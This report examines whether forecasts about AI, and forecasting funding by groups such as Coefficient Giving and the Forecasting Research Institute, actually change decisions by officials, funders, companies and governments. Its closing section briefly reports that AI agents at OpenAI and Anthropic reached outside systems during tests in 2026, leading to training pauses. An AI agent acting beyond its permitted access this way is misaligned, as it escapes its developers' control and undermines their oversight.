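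Forecasting questions fit decision-makers' needs poorly partly because forecasts have to be scored. Paal, in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, discusses what Tetlock calls the trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question must be concrete and resolve soon to be scored, but many important decisions depend on broader and more distant considerations. For example, it is easy to score a forecast of whether a model will pass a particular test by June, but a minister may care more about whether the government is regulating the right thing, and that question has no date on which it can be scored.

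A Norwegian tournament suggests that forecasters can relax this constraint a little. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran it for three years from 2017, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. It chose questions that were relevant to defence policy and took an average of 521 days to resolve, about four times as long as those in the American tournament that identified superforecasters. According to Paal, a group of unusually accurate forecasters still emerged, and they outperformed defence researchers with access to classified information. The whole tournament took less than half a year of one researcher's work, most of it spent writing questions. However, people planning AI policy for the 2030s need forecasts that look further ahead than 521 days.

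### Timing and format

Newport has spoken to dozens of policy officials about forecasting platforms and long research reports. Most laughed and said they did not have time for them, and others asked what the platforms were.

Independent research supports the complaint about time. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, surveyed 135 policy officials online, held six workshops with officials, and conducted 32 interviews with civil servants and research institutes. *Rapid policy making* (2025), the resulting report, covers issues that need a quick response but are not crises, such as a minister wanting something to announce. Officials working on these issues lack the procedures and extra resources that a crisis brings. They may have to skip the basic steps of good policymaking, and commissioning a forecast would be an easy step to drop.

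The Institute for Government also found that urgency can help officials cut through bureaucracy and try new methods. A tight deadline might therefore favour a forecaster who already works with the team, and rule out one officials would first have to find and hire. The research covered policymaking in general, so it confirms that officials are short of time, but not that this is why they ignore forecasts.

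Traditional forecasting is slow by comparison. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. By then ministers may have settled on an option. Newport also describes an earlier delay, in procurement. The British civil service's policy training team, which covers 50,000 officials, and the Bank of England were interested in workshops, but he could not raise enough money to last the six months procurement would take.

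Even a forecast that arrives in time may not reach the minister. In Britain, officials advise ministers in documents called submissions, which senior officials and the minister's private office check first. Newport says these reviewers would probably send back a submission containing a raw percentage as too technical. A minister who did receive the number would probably not know what to do with it, he says, and he worked with some who could not read a graph properly.

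In the American interviews, by contrast, most of the people Ciocca and colleagues spoke to preferred percentages to words, although one wanted them rounded to the nearest five to avoid overstating their precision. When asked what probability "moderately likely" meant, most gave answers between 50% and 75%. The interviewees wanted forecasts to appear in briefings that policymakers already read, including the president's daily brief, because they worried that separate products would be overlooked.

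The people who stated this preference were national security specialists, many of whom had handled intelligence estimates for years. Newport was describing what happens to documents on the way to politicians who may lack that background. A percentage could therefore suit the analyst who drafts a briefing but not the minister who receives it. One solution is for the analyst to use the number while drafting and explain its implications in the final text. Some members of Perry World House's working group suggested requiring analysts to include the platform's forecasts, but interviewees feared that this would be too rigid. Nearly all of them preferred to require only that analysts who disagree with the crowd explain why.

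AI forecasters may soon make speed and cost less important reasons that forecasts go unused. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) recounts the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. The writer, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that such a system can do a week of his research in half an hour. An official could then ask about several options in an afternoon and follow up on the answers. The main uncertainty is whether the systems can handle conditional questions. A November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post reports that, about a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

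Cheap AI forecasts will also show how much timing matters. If delay and cost have been the main obstacles to using forecasts, use should rise quickly once AI can produce a competent one in minutes. The early signs Newport describes are discouraging, because the toolmakers he spoke to had already automated forecasts and found that their users still did not know what to ask.

### Disagreement and small gains in accuracy

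Newport thinks forecasters care too much about accuracy. In his view, decision-makers do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, as long as neither is wildly wrong. The benefit comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart.

Suppose two advisers tell a minister that a testing rule "could well" prevent a serious accident, but one privately thinks the chance is 30% and the other 70%. They appear to agree, so the minister may approve the rule without hearing why one of them doubts it. Once they write down numbers, they have to explain the difference, and may find that they assumed different levels of compliance by companies.

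The American interviewees wanted to hear why analysts disagree with the crowd, which supports Newport here. The value-of-information argument does too, since a small gain in accuracy changes a choice only near a threshold. The LEAP panel is another example of disagreement that a single number can hide. The median expert expected a score of 33% on the hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Anyone planning for 2030 would have learned more from that quarter's reasons than from a slightly better median.

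Even after finding a disagreement, however, the minister still has to decide whether 30% or 70% is closer to the truth. Without a record of past accuracy, the more senior or more fluent adviser may prevail. Lifland's proposal for writing forecasting questions would deal with this. He would take one person who expects transformative AI by 2030 and another who expects it after 2100, and write questions about near-term events on which they disagree. The outcomes would show whose view of AI was holding up better. This method needs both the disagreement Newport values and the scoring he thinks forecasters overrate.

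Errors in AI forecasting can also be large. The AI Digest respondents were 20 points too low on cybersecurity tasks and expected about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. A government that planned for the lower figures might have put off work on defences. Newport's argument holds when comparing very good forecasters with each other, but much less well for subjects on which most of them have been wrong in the same direction.

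Newport also uses a different standard of success. He counts it as a victory if the final advice is unchanged but officials reached it through structured reasoning and exposed hidden risks. That might be conceptual use, and the risks they found could affect a later decision. But it is not instrumental use, so a department could meet Newport's standard without a forecast ever changing what it did.

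### Who is speaking

These witnesses tend to name the obstacle their own work would remove. Newport, who runs workshops, says officials need help with reasoning and choosing questions. Telling the Future, whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, says human forecasters are often too slow and expensive. Perry World House wanted a government platform and concentrated on how to design it and where to put it. They may all be right about their own part of the problem, since people often choose work they believe is needed, but their testimony is a poor guide to which obstacle matters most.

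Newport also openly complains that funders gave tens of millions of dollars to platforms and research while people trying to bring forecasting into institutions struggled for money, even after Britain closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar. The Swift Centre later received money to study the obstacles to forecasting, which Newport says he already knew about. His years in the Treasury make him a valuable witness on how submissions reach ministers, but he has a stake in how funders divide their money.

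The Perry World House interviews come closer to the users of forecasts, but some of the questions assumed that forecasting was worthwhile. Ciocca and colleagues asked, for example, how researchers could "better communicate the value of these initiatives to policymakers like yourself". They also asked people with experience of forecasting programmes whether they had used a forecast in a report or briefing, and why or why not. The answers would have been more useful than opinions about a future platform, but the published results do not tally them.

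Few decision-makers have publicly explained why they don't use forecasts. One exception is Wei Li, chief investment strategist at the asset manager BlackRock, who called point forecasts for strategic horizons "basically pointless" and said the firm was turning to scenarios. Cummings's remarks are second-hand, and neither Li nor Cummings was discussing AI policy. The officials who told Newport they had no time were speaking to someone who promotes forecasting. An official who had found a forecast unconvincing or politically awkward might have given him the same answer to be polite.

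## Case reports from AI funders

Some AI funders both pay for forecasts and make their own, and they explain their choices in public more often than companies or ministries do. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff are used to probabilities, so several of the obstacles that officials describe should matter less there.

### A forecasting fund that lasted two years

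Open Philanthropy had funded forecasting projects since 2015. In *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting was now a separate grantmaking area, with two full-time staff as of January 2024. They planned to fund accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly affect important decisions, and projects that helped decision-makers adopt forecasting.

Before the change of name, Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* listed 31 grants worth more than $44 million. An earlier copy of the same page from Open Philanthropy listed 22, worth more than $26 million. Three organisations received the largest known grants:

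| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland laboratory | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers, over two years | $7,993,780 |
| Metaculus | Its public platform, May 2022 | $5,500,000 |
| Metaculus | Its public platform, a later grant | $3,000,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Research on forecasting methods and existential risk, over three years | $6,305,675 |
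| Forecasting Research Institute | Further research, over three years from February 2025 | $10,080,000 |

The last figure comes from Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, a record kept by the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money. If the $44 million includes all five grants, they make up about three-quarters of it.

The programme's page gave only running totals, but an outside tally puts the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's award would be almost two-thirds of that. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed more than $1 billion that year, so forecasting received at most about 1.6% of it. Tereick had put the share at about 1% in 2024.

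The fund closed soon after inviting new applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning, with a deadline of 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient announced that it was winding the fund down and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as its main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI.

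Neither notice gives a reason. Coefficient may have lost confidence in forecasting, or decided that it works better as part of AI grantmaking than as a separate cause. The second explanation better fits the continuing grants and a Coefficient funding call, reposted on 19 March in CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), that still listed forecasting as an interest. But a funder with strong private evidence that forecasts were improving important decisions would probably not have cut back a round it had just advertised. Tereick had also expected to judge the programme's success after five to ten years, and it had run for little more than two.

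The closure is therefore modest evidence that the fund's results disappointed Coefficient, and very weak evidence about whether forecasts change decisions in general. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, about a small institute that built forecasting software, includes a comment on fundraising which says that the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient's forecasting fund "both closed fairly quickly". But funds can close for unrelated reasons, and the FTX Future Fund closed because the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it collapsed.

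Forecasting projects must now compete with other AI work for the same grant money. Some have already lost funding. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter on the field, disclosed in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant related to it would not be renewed. EA Funds, a smaller funder that launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, still lists forecasting among the fields it supports.

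In its February request, the fund also recognised that accuracy was not enough when choosing projects. It gave the example of a candidate whose chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, with no clear implication for what most people should do, and it preferred conditional forecasts. Experience with decision-makers, or evidence that they wanted the project, counted in an applicant's favour. But the fund listed this among the criteria that a successful application was least likely to need, so it could easily support a good tool that nobody had asked for.

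### Forecasts about its own grants

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its own decisions in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the purpose was to make explicit the predictions that already played a part in those decisions, so that staff could check them later.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how the foundation records and scores its predictions. A staff member who recommends a grant writes up the case for it and can add predictions in an optional section. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by 2018. Once the foundation approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The same staff member usually marks them true or false when the grant comes up for renewal or when they fall due. A dashboard then shows staff how often the events they rated 70% likely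 happened.

By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring and 743 had a verdict of true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that staff would have earned by answering 50% every time. A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were, and it is 0.25 when half of them happen, as about half did here. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. The staff's probabilities therefore closely matched how often events happened, but they did not separate the outcomes very well.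 Sorting the predictions into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did, would give the same resolution.

Whether that much resolution is useful depends on the funder's threshold. If a project is worth funding only when its chance of success exceeds 50%, sorting projects into those two piles would determine which ones get funded. A funder who accepts a one-in-five chance would support both piles, so the sorting wouldn't change the funder's decisions.

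The staff were overconfident in their most certain predictions. Events they rated more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such predictions, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the eight were independent and each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would have come true less than 1% of the time.

These scores may overstate accuracy, because the forecasters chose their own questions and judged their own answers. On the other hand, Prieto says that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and he was unsure whether spending longer on them would be worth it.

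It is harder to tell whether the forecasts changed any grants. Staff write them as part of a recommendation to fund something, so the forecaster has usually already decided to support the grant. The database covers only approved grants, so they can't be compared with rejected projects. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected decisions, a staff member was unsure but said that decision-makers probably treated them as one piece of evidence among several. The reader had suggested that staff might inflate a probability to help get a grant approved. If so, some of the forecasts would be examples of symbolic use within the foundation.

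Forecasts are more likely to affect renewals, because scoring old predictions makes staff look at what a grantee failed to do before they fund it again. Coefficient could test this by comparing renewal rates for grants whose predictions came true with rates for those whose predictions failed. Even if the rates differed, the forecasts might not be the cause, because staff might have declined to renew after a missed milestone anyway.

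In 2019 the foundation also commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. After 69 of them had resolved, Prieto (2023) reviewed the forecasts' accuracy in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Tereick confirmed that Open Philanthropy made its past forecasting grants partly to help with its own decisions, but he did not name a decision they had helped with.

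### From a tournament to a request for proposals

The best-documented claim that a forecasting project changed a funder's decision concerns the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 exercise on long-term risks. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

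The tournament findings that reached the funder concerned benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says participants expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, meaning that the best systems would score too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful in comparing them. The findings also suggested that progress on these benchmarks was not a crux in the disagreement about AI's impact, since sceptics and worriers could agree about future scores and still disagree about what AI would do to the world.

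According to Rosenberg, these results partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better benchmarks. He says the institute was told that the tournament had played a role in the idea and the launch. He also says the published request cites the tournament. This is better evidence than most claims of influence have, because there is a specific decision and a reason why the finding should lead to it. But the account of what happened inside the foundation comes second-hand from the organisation that would get the credit, and staff could have cited the tournament even if they had already made the decision.

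Open Philanthropy could also have learned about saturation without a tournament. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 86% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and anyone following AI could see that such tests would soon be too easy. The finding about cruxes was harder to get, because somebody had to ask the same people about both test scores and risks to learn that the scores didn't explain their disagreement. If the tournament made a difference, it was probably through this finding, which gave the foundation a reason to want a different kind of benchmark rather than just a harder one.

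One of the foundation's requests fits that description. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes a call for projects "benchmarking LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks", meaning tests of whether language models can do work that matters outside an exam. If this is the request Rosenberg meant, its wording matches the tournament's findings well. The institute itself received $100,000 through the same call to build a test of how well language models forecast.

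AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected, so the tests stopped being useful even sooner and the reason to pay for new ones was stronger. A forecast can be inaccurate and still support the right decision if the error doesn't change which decision is right.

Tereick claims a wider effect, saying the tournament "certainly affected the personal beliefs" of some people in effective altruism, and through them the movement's spending and careers. He doesn't name these people or say how their beliefs changed. The tournament could have influenced funding in either direction, because readers who trusted the superforecasters could have become less worried about AI, while those who had expected experts to dismiss the danger could have become more worried.

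### Timelines and the movement of money

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive have probably affected funding more than any tournament has. In a comment on Tereick's announcement, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed, without giving figures, that work on AI timelines had shifted more charitable money in the preceding few years than any other research.

Cotra drafted her biological anchors report in 2020 as a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. It put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the foundation, used the report to argue publicly that this could be the most important century in history. In a passage quoted beneath Tereick's announcement, he notes that no AI model had yet been even 1% as big as a human brain in terms of computation, and that this would soon change. He concludes that AI able to automate scientific progress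 is more likely than not this century.

The report cannot have caused Open Philanthropy to enter the field. Coefficient Giving dates its support for AI safety to 2015, and Karnofsky published an estimate in 2016 of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He also observed that the report's new method gave results similar to those of the latest survey of AI researchers, so someone who had read only the survey would have reached much the same view. The report may have made the foundation more confident or led it to spend more. But the foundation's AI spending also grew after ChatGPT made the subject far more prominent, so the report's effect is hard to estimate.

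80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, changed course more visibly. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate its effort on artificial general intelligence, partly because such systems had become plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have expected five years earlier. This new belief seems to have increased the effort the charity put into AI without changing its priority ranking, since it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. The charity based the belief on the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress. A published forecast may have helped its staff interpret those trends, but they could also have followed the trends without one.

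Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives a rare first-person account of a funder changing his mind. In his letter of March 2026, he writes that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. For years he had expected progress to slow, but he now saw continued fast progress as the default. His evidence includes the tournament's forecasts of AI progress, which were too low. Because the forecasts recorded what informed people had expected, their errors helped him see whose view of AI had held up.

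The actions Berger describes are harder to attribute to this change of mind. A senior colleague, Claire Zabel, is building a team to prepare for the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon, but this was already a goal in early 2025, before the advances that impressed him most. Spending changed most in technical AI safety, where grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger's main explanation is that better AI models had made practical safety research easier, so progress now depended on money and talent. He also mentions urgency, which suggests that timelines played some part.

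Coefficient has also made itself less sensitive to timelines by spreading its money across work that should be useful in many futures. This is sensible when nobody knows which forecast to trust, but a new forecast then has to be very persuasive to change where much of the money goes.

Even a large, sympathetic funder can agree with a strategic analysis and still not know what to fund. Several of the foundation's senior AI strategy researchers, including Cotra, left in 2025, and Berger says he increasingly needs people who can turn outside research into grant plans. He gives the example of a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety work, which he says is still a long way from a funding plan.

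A forecast about donors may have had a more direct effect than forecasts about AI. EA Funds says it designed its Transformative AI Fund on a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations. The expected money comes largely from staff at AI companies. According to an essay quoted in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders alone could be worth $37.8 billion. Even without a precise probability, the bet gives the fund a clear action, which is to build organisations now that can spend the money later.

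### The dispute of 2026

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argued in 2026 that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, and said he could not point to a case where that money had led to demonstrably better decisions about something they cared about. Rosenberg replied at length for the Forecasting Research Institute, and many people who work in the field joined the argument.

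Abramovitch's total is difficult to confirm. Coefficient, the largest funder, published a figure less than half as large. The rest would have to come from later grants, other donors, and investments in companies such as Manifold, which Tereick says Open Philanthropy never funded. The exact sum matters little to the argument, because even $44 million is a lot to spend without a visible result.

He compared forecasting with causes whose results people can count, such as hens out of cages and lives saved by malaria nets. A supporter of forecasting could object that nobody expects a weather service to count the people it helped. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the software institute QURI, had made a similar point under Tereick's announcement two years earlier, comparing forecasting to accounting, which seldom leads to one large decision but helps guide an organisation. But companies and charities pay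 for accounting out of their own budgets because they notice quickly when it goes wrong. As Abramovitch points out, there is little sign of organisations paying forecasting teams in the same way, although Gooen took Open Philanthropy's repeated purchases of forecasts on its own questions as evidence that it found them useful.

Even people who like forecasting accepted much of Abramovitch's description. His post won a prize in an essay contest run by Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. The contest's organiser, who helped create Manifold, disagreed with his conclusion and thought it was no longer worth arguing about after the closure of Coefficient's fund. But the organiser had included a forecasting category in the contest because effective altruists did not seem to be using forecasts to make better decisions, despite all the money invested in forecasting.

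Rosenberg answered with examples, the most specific public one being the benchmark request. He also said that Coefficient had commissioned research from the institute to inform its grants, and that the institute had advised government agencies and its work had affected decisions at AI companies, mostly in ways he could not disclose. He listed citations in newspapers and major reports for policymakers, but these don't show that the work changed any decision.

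Confidential cases deserve some weight, since decision-makers who rely on private advice have good reasons not to publicise it. Rosenberg says the institute shows the details to its funders and asks them to judge the value. This makes Coefficient the best-informed outside judge, but its actions are ambiguous. It awarded the institute $10 million in February 2025, which suggests that the evidence impressed it, but closed its forecasting fund thirteen months later. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected Coefficient to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. Those grants must now compete with other AI work, so if Coefficient makes them, they will be better evidence of its opinion than the dedicated fund was.

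Rosenberg also argued that forecasts about AI already drive careers and public debate. He cited *AI 2027*, the advice of 80,000 Hours, and the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027. None of these came from the tournaments and expert panels that the disputed grants paid for. The examples show that predictions can influence people and that it would be good to know which ones to believe, which is a reason to do the institute's research. They don't show that decision-makers will prefer a careful panel's forecast to a vivid scenario once they have both.

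He then said that critics should compare the institute with think tanks and data publishers, such as Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure. This is a fairer comparison than malaria nets. But Rosenberg admits that most attempts to evaluate such organisations have disappointed him. If nobody knows how much good think tanks do, showing that forecasting resembles them doesn't show that it is worth funding. One commenter argued that the reply relied mostly on its AI examples, so funders should judge forecasting against other ways of making AI safer, which is a higher bar. Rosenberg largely accepted this comparison and proposed treating "AI measurement" as its own field alongside technical safety and governance.

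He also argued that because governments and philanthropists spend billions of dollars on AI policy, it seems reasonable to spend a tiny fraction of that on knowing what to expect. The institute's latest award comes to $3.36 million a year. If its forecasts informed all of Coefficient's $157 million in technical safety grants, they would need to make those grants 2.1% more valuable to cover the award. If they informed only a twentieth of the grants, they would need to make that twentieth 43% more valuable. Other users would lower these percentages only if they also acted on the forecasts.

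Vivalt, who is running a trial of forecasts, asked in the same debate what share of an organisation's spending forecasts inform, and how much they change it. She said she could name organisations and governments interested in forecasts whose combined budgets exceed $100 billion a year, but she thought the vast majority of interested places would do nothing substantive with the forecasts. She proposed that people in the field pool the private cases they know of and make rough estimates, and she offered to describe hers to an outsider in confidence. This could be done well before any trial has results. Abramovitch, however, doubted that people can sensibly multiply small chances by very large sums.

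Other commenters objected that showing a forecast informed a policy does not show that it improved the policy. One critic thought superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were far too low, and that the institute's advice could therefore have made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that this work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, since both groups underestimated AI progress. But the critic had no evidence of harm, and low long-run estimates of extinction risk do not imply bad advice about laboratory safeguards. Settling the matter would require knowing what the companies planned before the advice, what they did after it, and whether the forecasts behind it proved accurate.

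Both sides had interests at stake. Abramovitch warned Rosenberg that people find it hard to doubt something their job depends on. He noted that he would gain status if people thought forecasting useful, which makes his criticism more credible, although a bold attack on a popular cause can also win attention. Rosenberg said that the impact of forecasting research was "far from the dream" he had long had for it, and that he was uncertain whether it would achieve enough. They disagree less about forecasting's record than about whether the next few years will be different. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and he points out that serious efforts to work directly with decision-makers are only a few years old.

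The founder of Cultivate Labs, the software company that helped run INFER, mostly agreed with Abramovitch about the results but disagreed about the cause. Over 20 years his two companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks. He said that customers cancelled because too few employees took part, or because leaders ignored accurate forecasts that would have required them to admit a mistake or give up some control, but never because the forecasts were inaccurate. He sells forecasting software, so he has reason to blame his customers' politics rather than his product. But his account fits the record of the platforms at Google and in the American intelligence agencies, and it implies that paying for more accurate forecasts would not help. He wanted funders to pay instead for studies of what set apart the rare organisations that had made forecasts part of their decisions.

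## Case reports from AI companies and governments

AI companies and governments rarely explain their decisions as openly as Coefficient does. The public record usually consists of an analysis, a later decision that resembles it, and someone's claim that the analysis led to the decision.

### A test for tracing influence

Four questions help to judge such a claim:

1. Did the analysis come before the decision?
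2. Did the decision-maker know about it?
3. Does the decision-maker credit it?
4. Could something else explain the decision just as well?

If the decision came first, the analysis did not cause it. The relevant date is when the decision-maker chose, which may be months before the announcement. The decision-maker must also have known the analysis in some form, though officials can pick up its conclusions from colleagues without reading it. The credit officials give can be misleading. Von der Leyen's office credited three chief executives for a date that probably made no difference to her budget, while officials who act on confidential advice may credit nobody.

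Whether an analysis changed a decision is usually the hardest question to answer, and it depends on how likely the decision was without the analysis. Suppose a think tank's report raises the chance that a government will adopt a testing rule by 20 percentage points, and never dissuades a government that would otherwise have adopted it. If the chance rises from 60% to 80%, there is a one-in-four chance (20/80) that a government that received the report and adopted the rule did so because of the report. If it rises from 5% to 25%, the chance is four in five (20/25). A surprising decision is therefore better evidence of influence than one the government would probably have made anyway.

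### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

Vance's statement that he had read *AI 2027* answers only the second question. The scenario reached him through publicity, not through a forecasting platform or an official briefing. *Powerful Predictions* describes how the creators of *AI 2027* promoted it through the blog Astral Codex Ten, podcasts, social media and a striking website. The New York Times also published a long interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), under a headline about "Total A.I. Domination". Few forecasting tournaments have received nearly as much attention.

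It is harder to find a decision that the scenario influenced. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, and the administration had to take a position on Douthat's question about a pause. Trump refused to slow down. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he said that "whoever wins AI wins". Vance had doubted a pause for much the same reason, telling Douthat that China might carry on. Even if the scenario made a pause seem more reasonable to Vance, it did not change Trump's decision.

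Vance may still have argued privately for more caution and lost. The scenario may also have made him less cautious, since it describes a race between the United States and China. Someone who already saw AI as a contest could finish it more worried about losing than about the technology. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need a memo or a later statement in which Vance named a policy he had reconsidered.

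### *Situational Awareness* and a Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would end up running a national project to build it. Ivanka Trump, the future president's daughter, shared the essays on social media.

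Five months later, on 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a similar proposal. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

The timing and content of the commission's proposal are consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, but they do not show that the commissioners had read him. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a journalist's critique of the commission's report, does not mention him. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave Reuters a different reason for the proposal, saying that China was racing towards AGI. He added that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

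The critique found little in the report to support Helberg's claim. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times in its 793 pages and 344 endnotes, always in the sections that recommend building it. The commission's top recommendation therefore does not seem to have come from its own research, which makes an outside source more likely. That source could be Aschenbrenner, or it could be OpenAI, whose chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told a Washington think tank the week before that the United States faced a "compute gap" with China.

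The commission was also likely to recommend competing harder with China regardless of what anyone had written about AGI, because its job is to watch for threats from China. Only the more unusual part of its proposal, a crash programme to build AGI, suggests that the commission had seen someone's forecast of AGI. Several people were making such forecasts in 2024.

The journalist also found basic errors in the report. It refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds. A reader, Seth, replied that people can get such details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. He added that China might have only recently adopted a secret policy of racing. The journalist answered that if a commission devoted to China could not find evidence of a race, that was fairly good evidence that there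 was none.

If Aschenbrenner did influence the commission, it adopted his conclusion without his argument. His essays give reasons for expecting AGI soon, which readers could check and dispute, while the recommendation simply treats AGI as something to acquire. The journalist compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped to justify a huge military build-up, although new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. An inaccurate estimate can evidently affect policy if it supports something powerful people already want.

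The commission can only advise, and Congress would have to create and pay for any such programme. So even if *Situational Awareness* inspired the recommendation, the result was more advice, though from an official body.

### Expert assessments and private advice

Governments sometimes commission analysis themselves. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which they requested at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the large group of experts who write it. They summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and leave the choice of policy to governments.

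This arrangement makes the second question of the test easy to answer, since a government presumably knows about a report it commissioned. But the experts do not recommend particular policies, so an outsider has no proposal to match to a later decision. The dates also rule out influence on the main terms of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, five months before the first interim edition came out.

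The International AI Safety Report may matter more as a way to spread other people's forecasts. Rosenberg says that it prominently cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute, as do Stanford's AI Index and some RAND studies. Officials who don't use forecasting platforms might see forecasts there.

Epoch AI's contact with the British government is a little better documented. The government cited Epoch's work in 2023, and *Powerful Predictions* says Epoch reported supporting the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that year through consultations and collaborations. Neither the citation nor Epoch's account identifies a policy that the research changed.

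The Forecasting Research Institute's claims are stronger but harder for outsiders to check. Rosenberg made them while defending his field in the funding dispute.

| Who received the work | What Rosenberg says happened | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Research on biological and cyber risks affected important decisions, including decisions about safety policies | A published study of AI and biological risk, but no named company or decision |
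| Senior US national security officials | They took an interest in findings that AI might soon match the best human forecasters | The benchmark and its results, but not the officials' response |
| The Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The institute gave presentations and has continuing contacts | The subjects the institute publishes on, but not what the agencies used |

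Only the first row contains a claim that forecasts affected decisions at identifiable kinds of organisation. The claim is plausible because AI companies need conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted attack, and Rosenberg says decision-makers find this kind of forecast most useful. A company has to choose its safeguards before it knows how people will misuse a model, and experts' estimates may be the best evidence available.

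Company policies offer only partial evidence that forecasts influence AI companies. *Powerful Predictions* reports that Anthropic hoped to improve the informal predictions in its safety policy until it could rely on them to judge risks. It found only a passing mention of forecasting in OpenAI's policy and no explicit use of it in Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy shows that the company was open to forecasting, but it doesn't show that Anthropic followed advice from an outside institute.

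The companies' behaviour may also have other explanations, since they employ their own specialists, run their own tests and consult other outside experts. One critic of Rosenberg's account thought they would probably have behaved the same way without his institute. The critic cannot prove this, but Rosenberg cannot easily refute it while the details remain secret.

A company could settle much of the argument by stating that it had planned one level of protection, received a forecast, and then chosen a higher level. It could do so without describing the protection or revealing anything dangerous. The statement would be more convincing if the company had recorded its original plan before commissioning the forecast. Until a client makes such a statement, the claim about companies depends on the word of an organisation that benefits from it.

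### Why incidents led to pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their agents had reached outside systems during tests. Researchers had warned for years that capable AI systems might act in ways their developers did not intend. The incidents may have led the companies to pause when forecasts could not.

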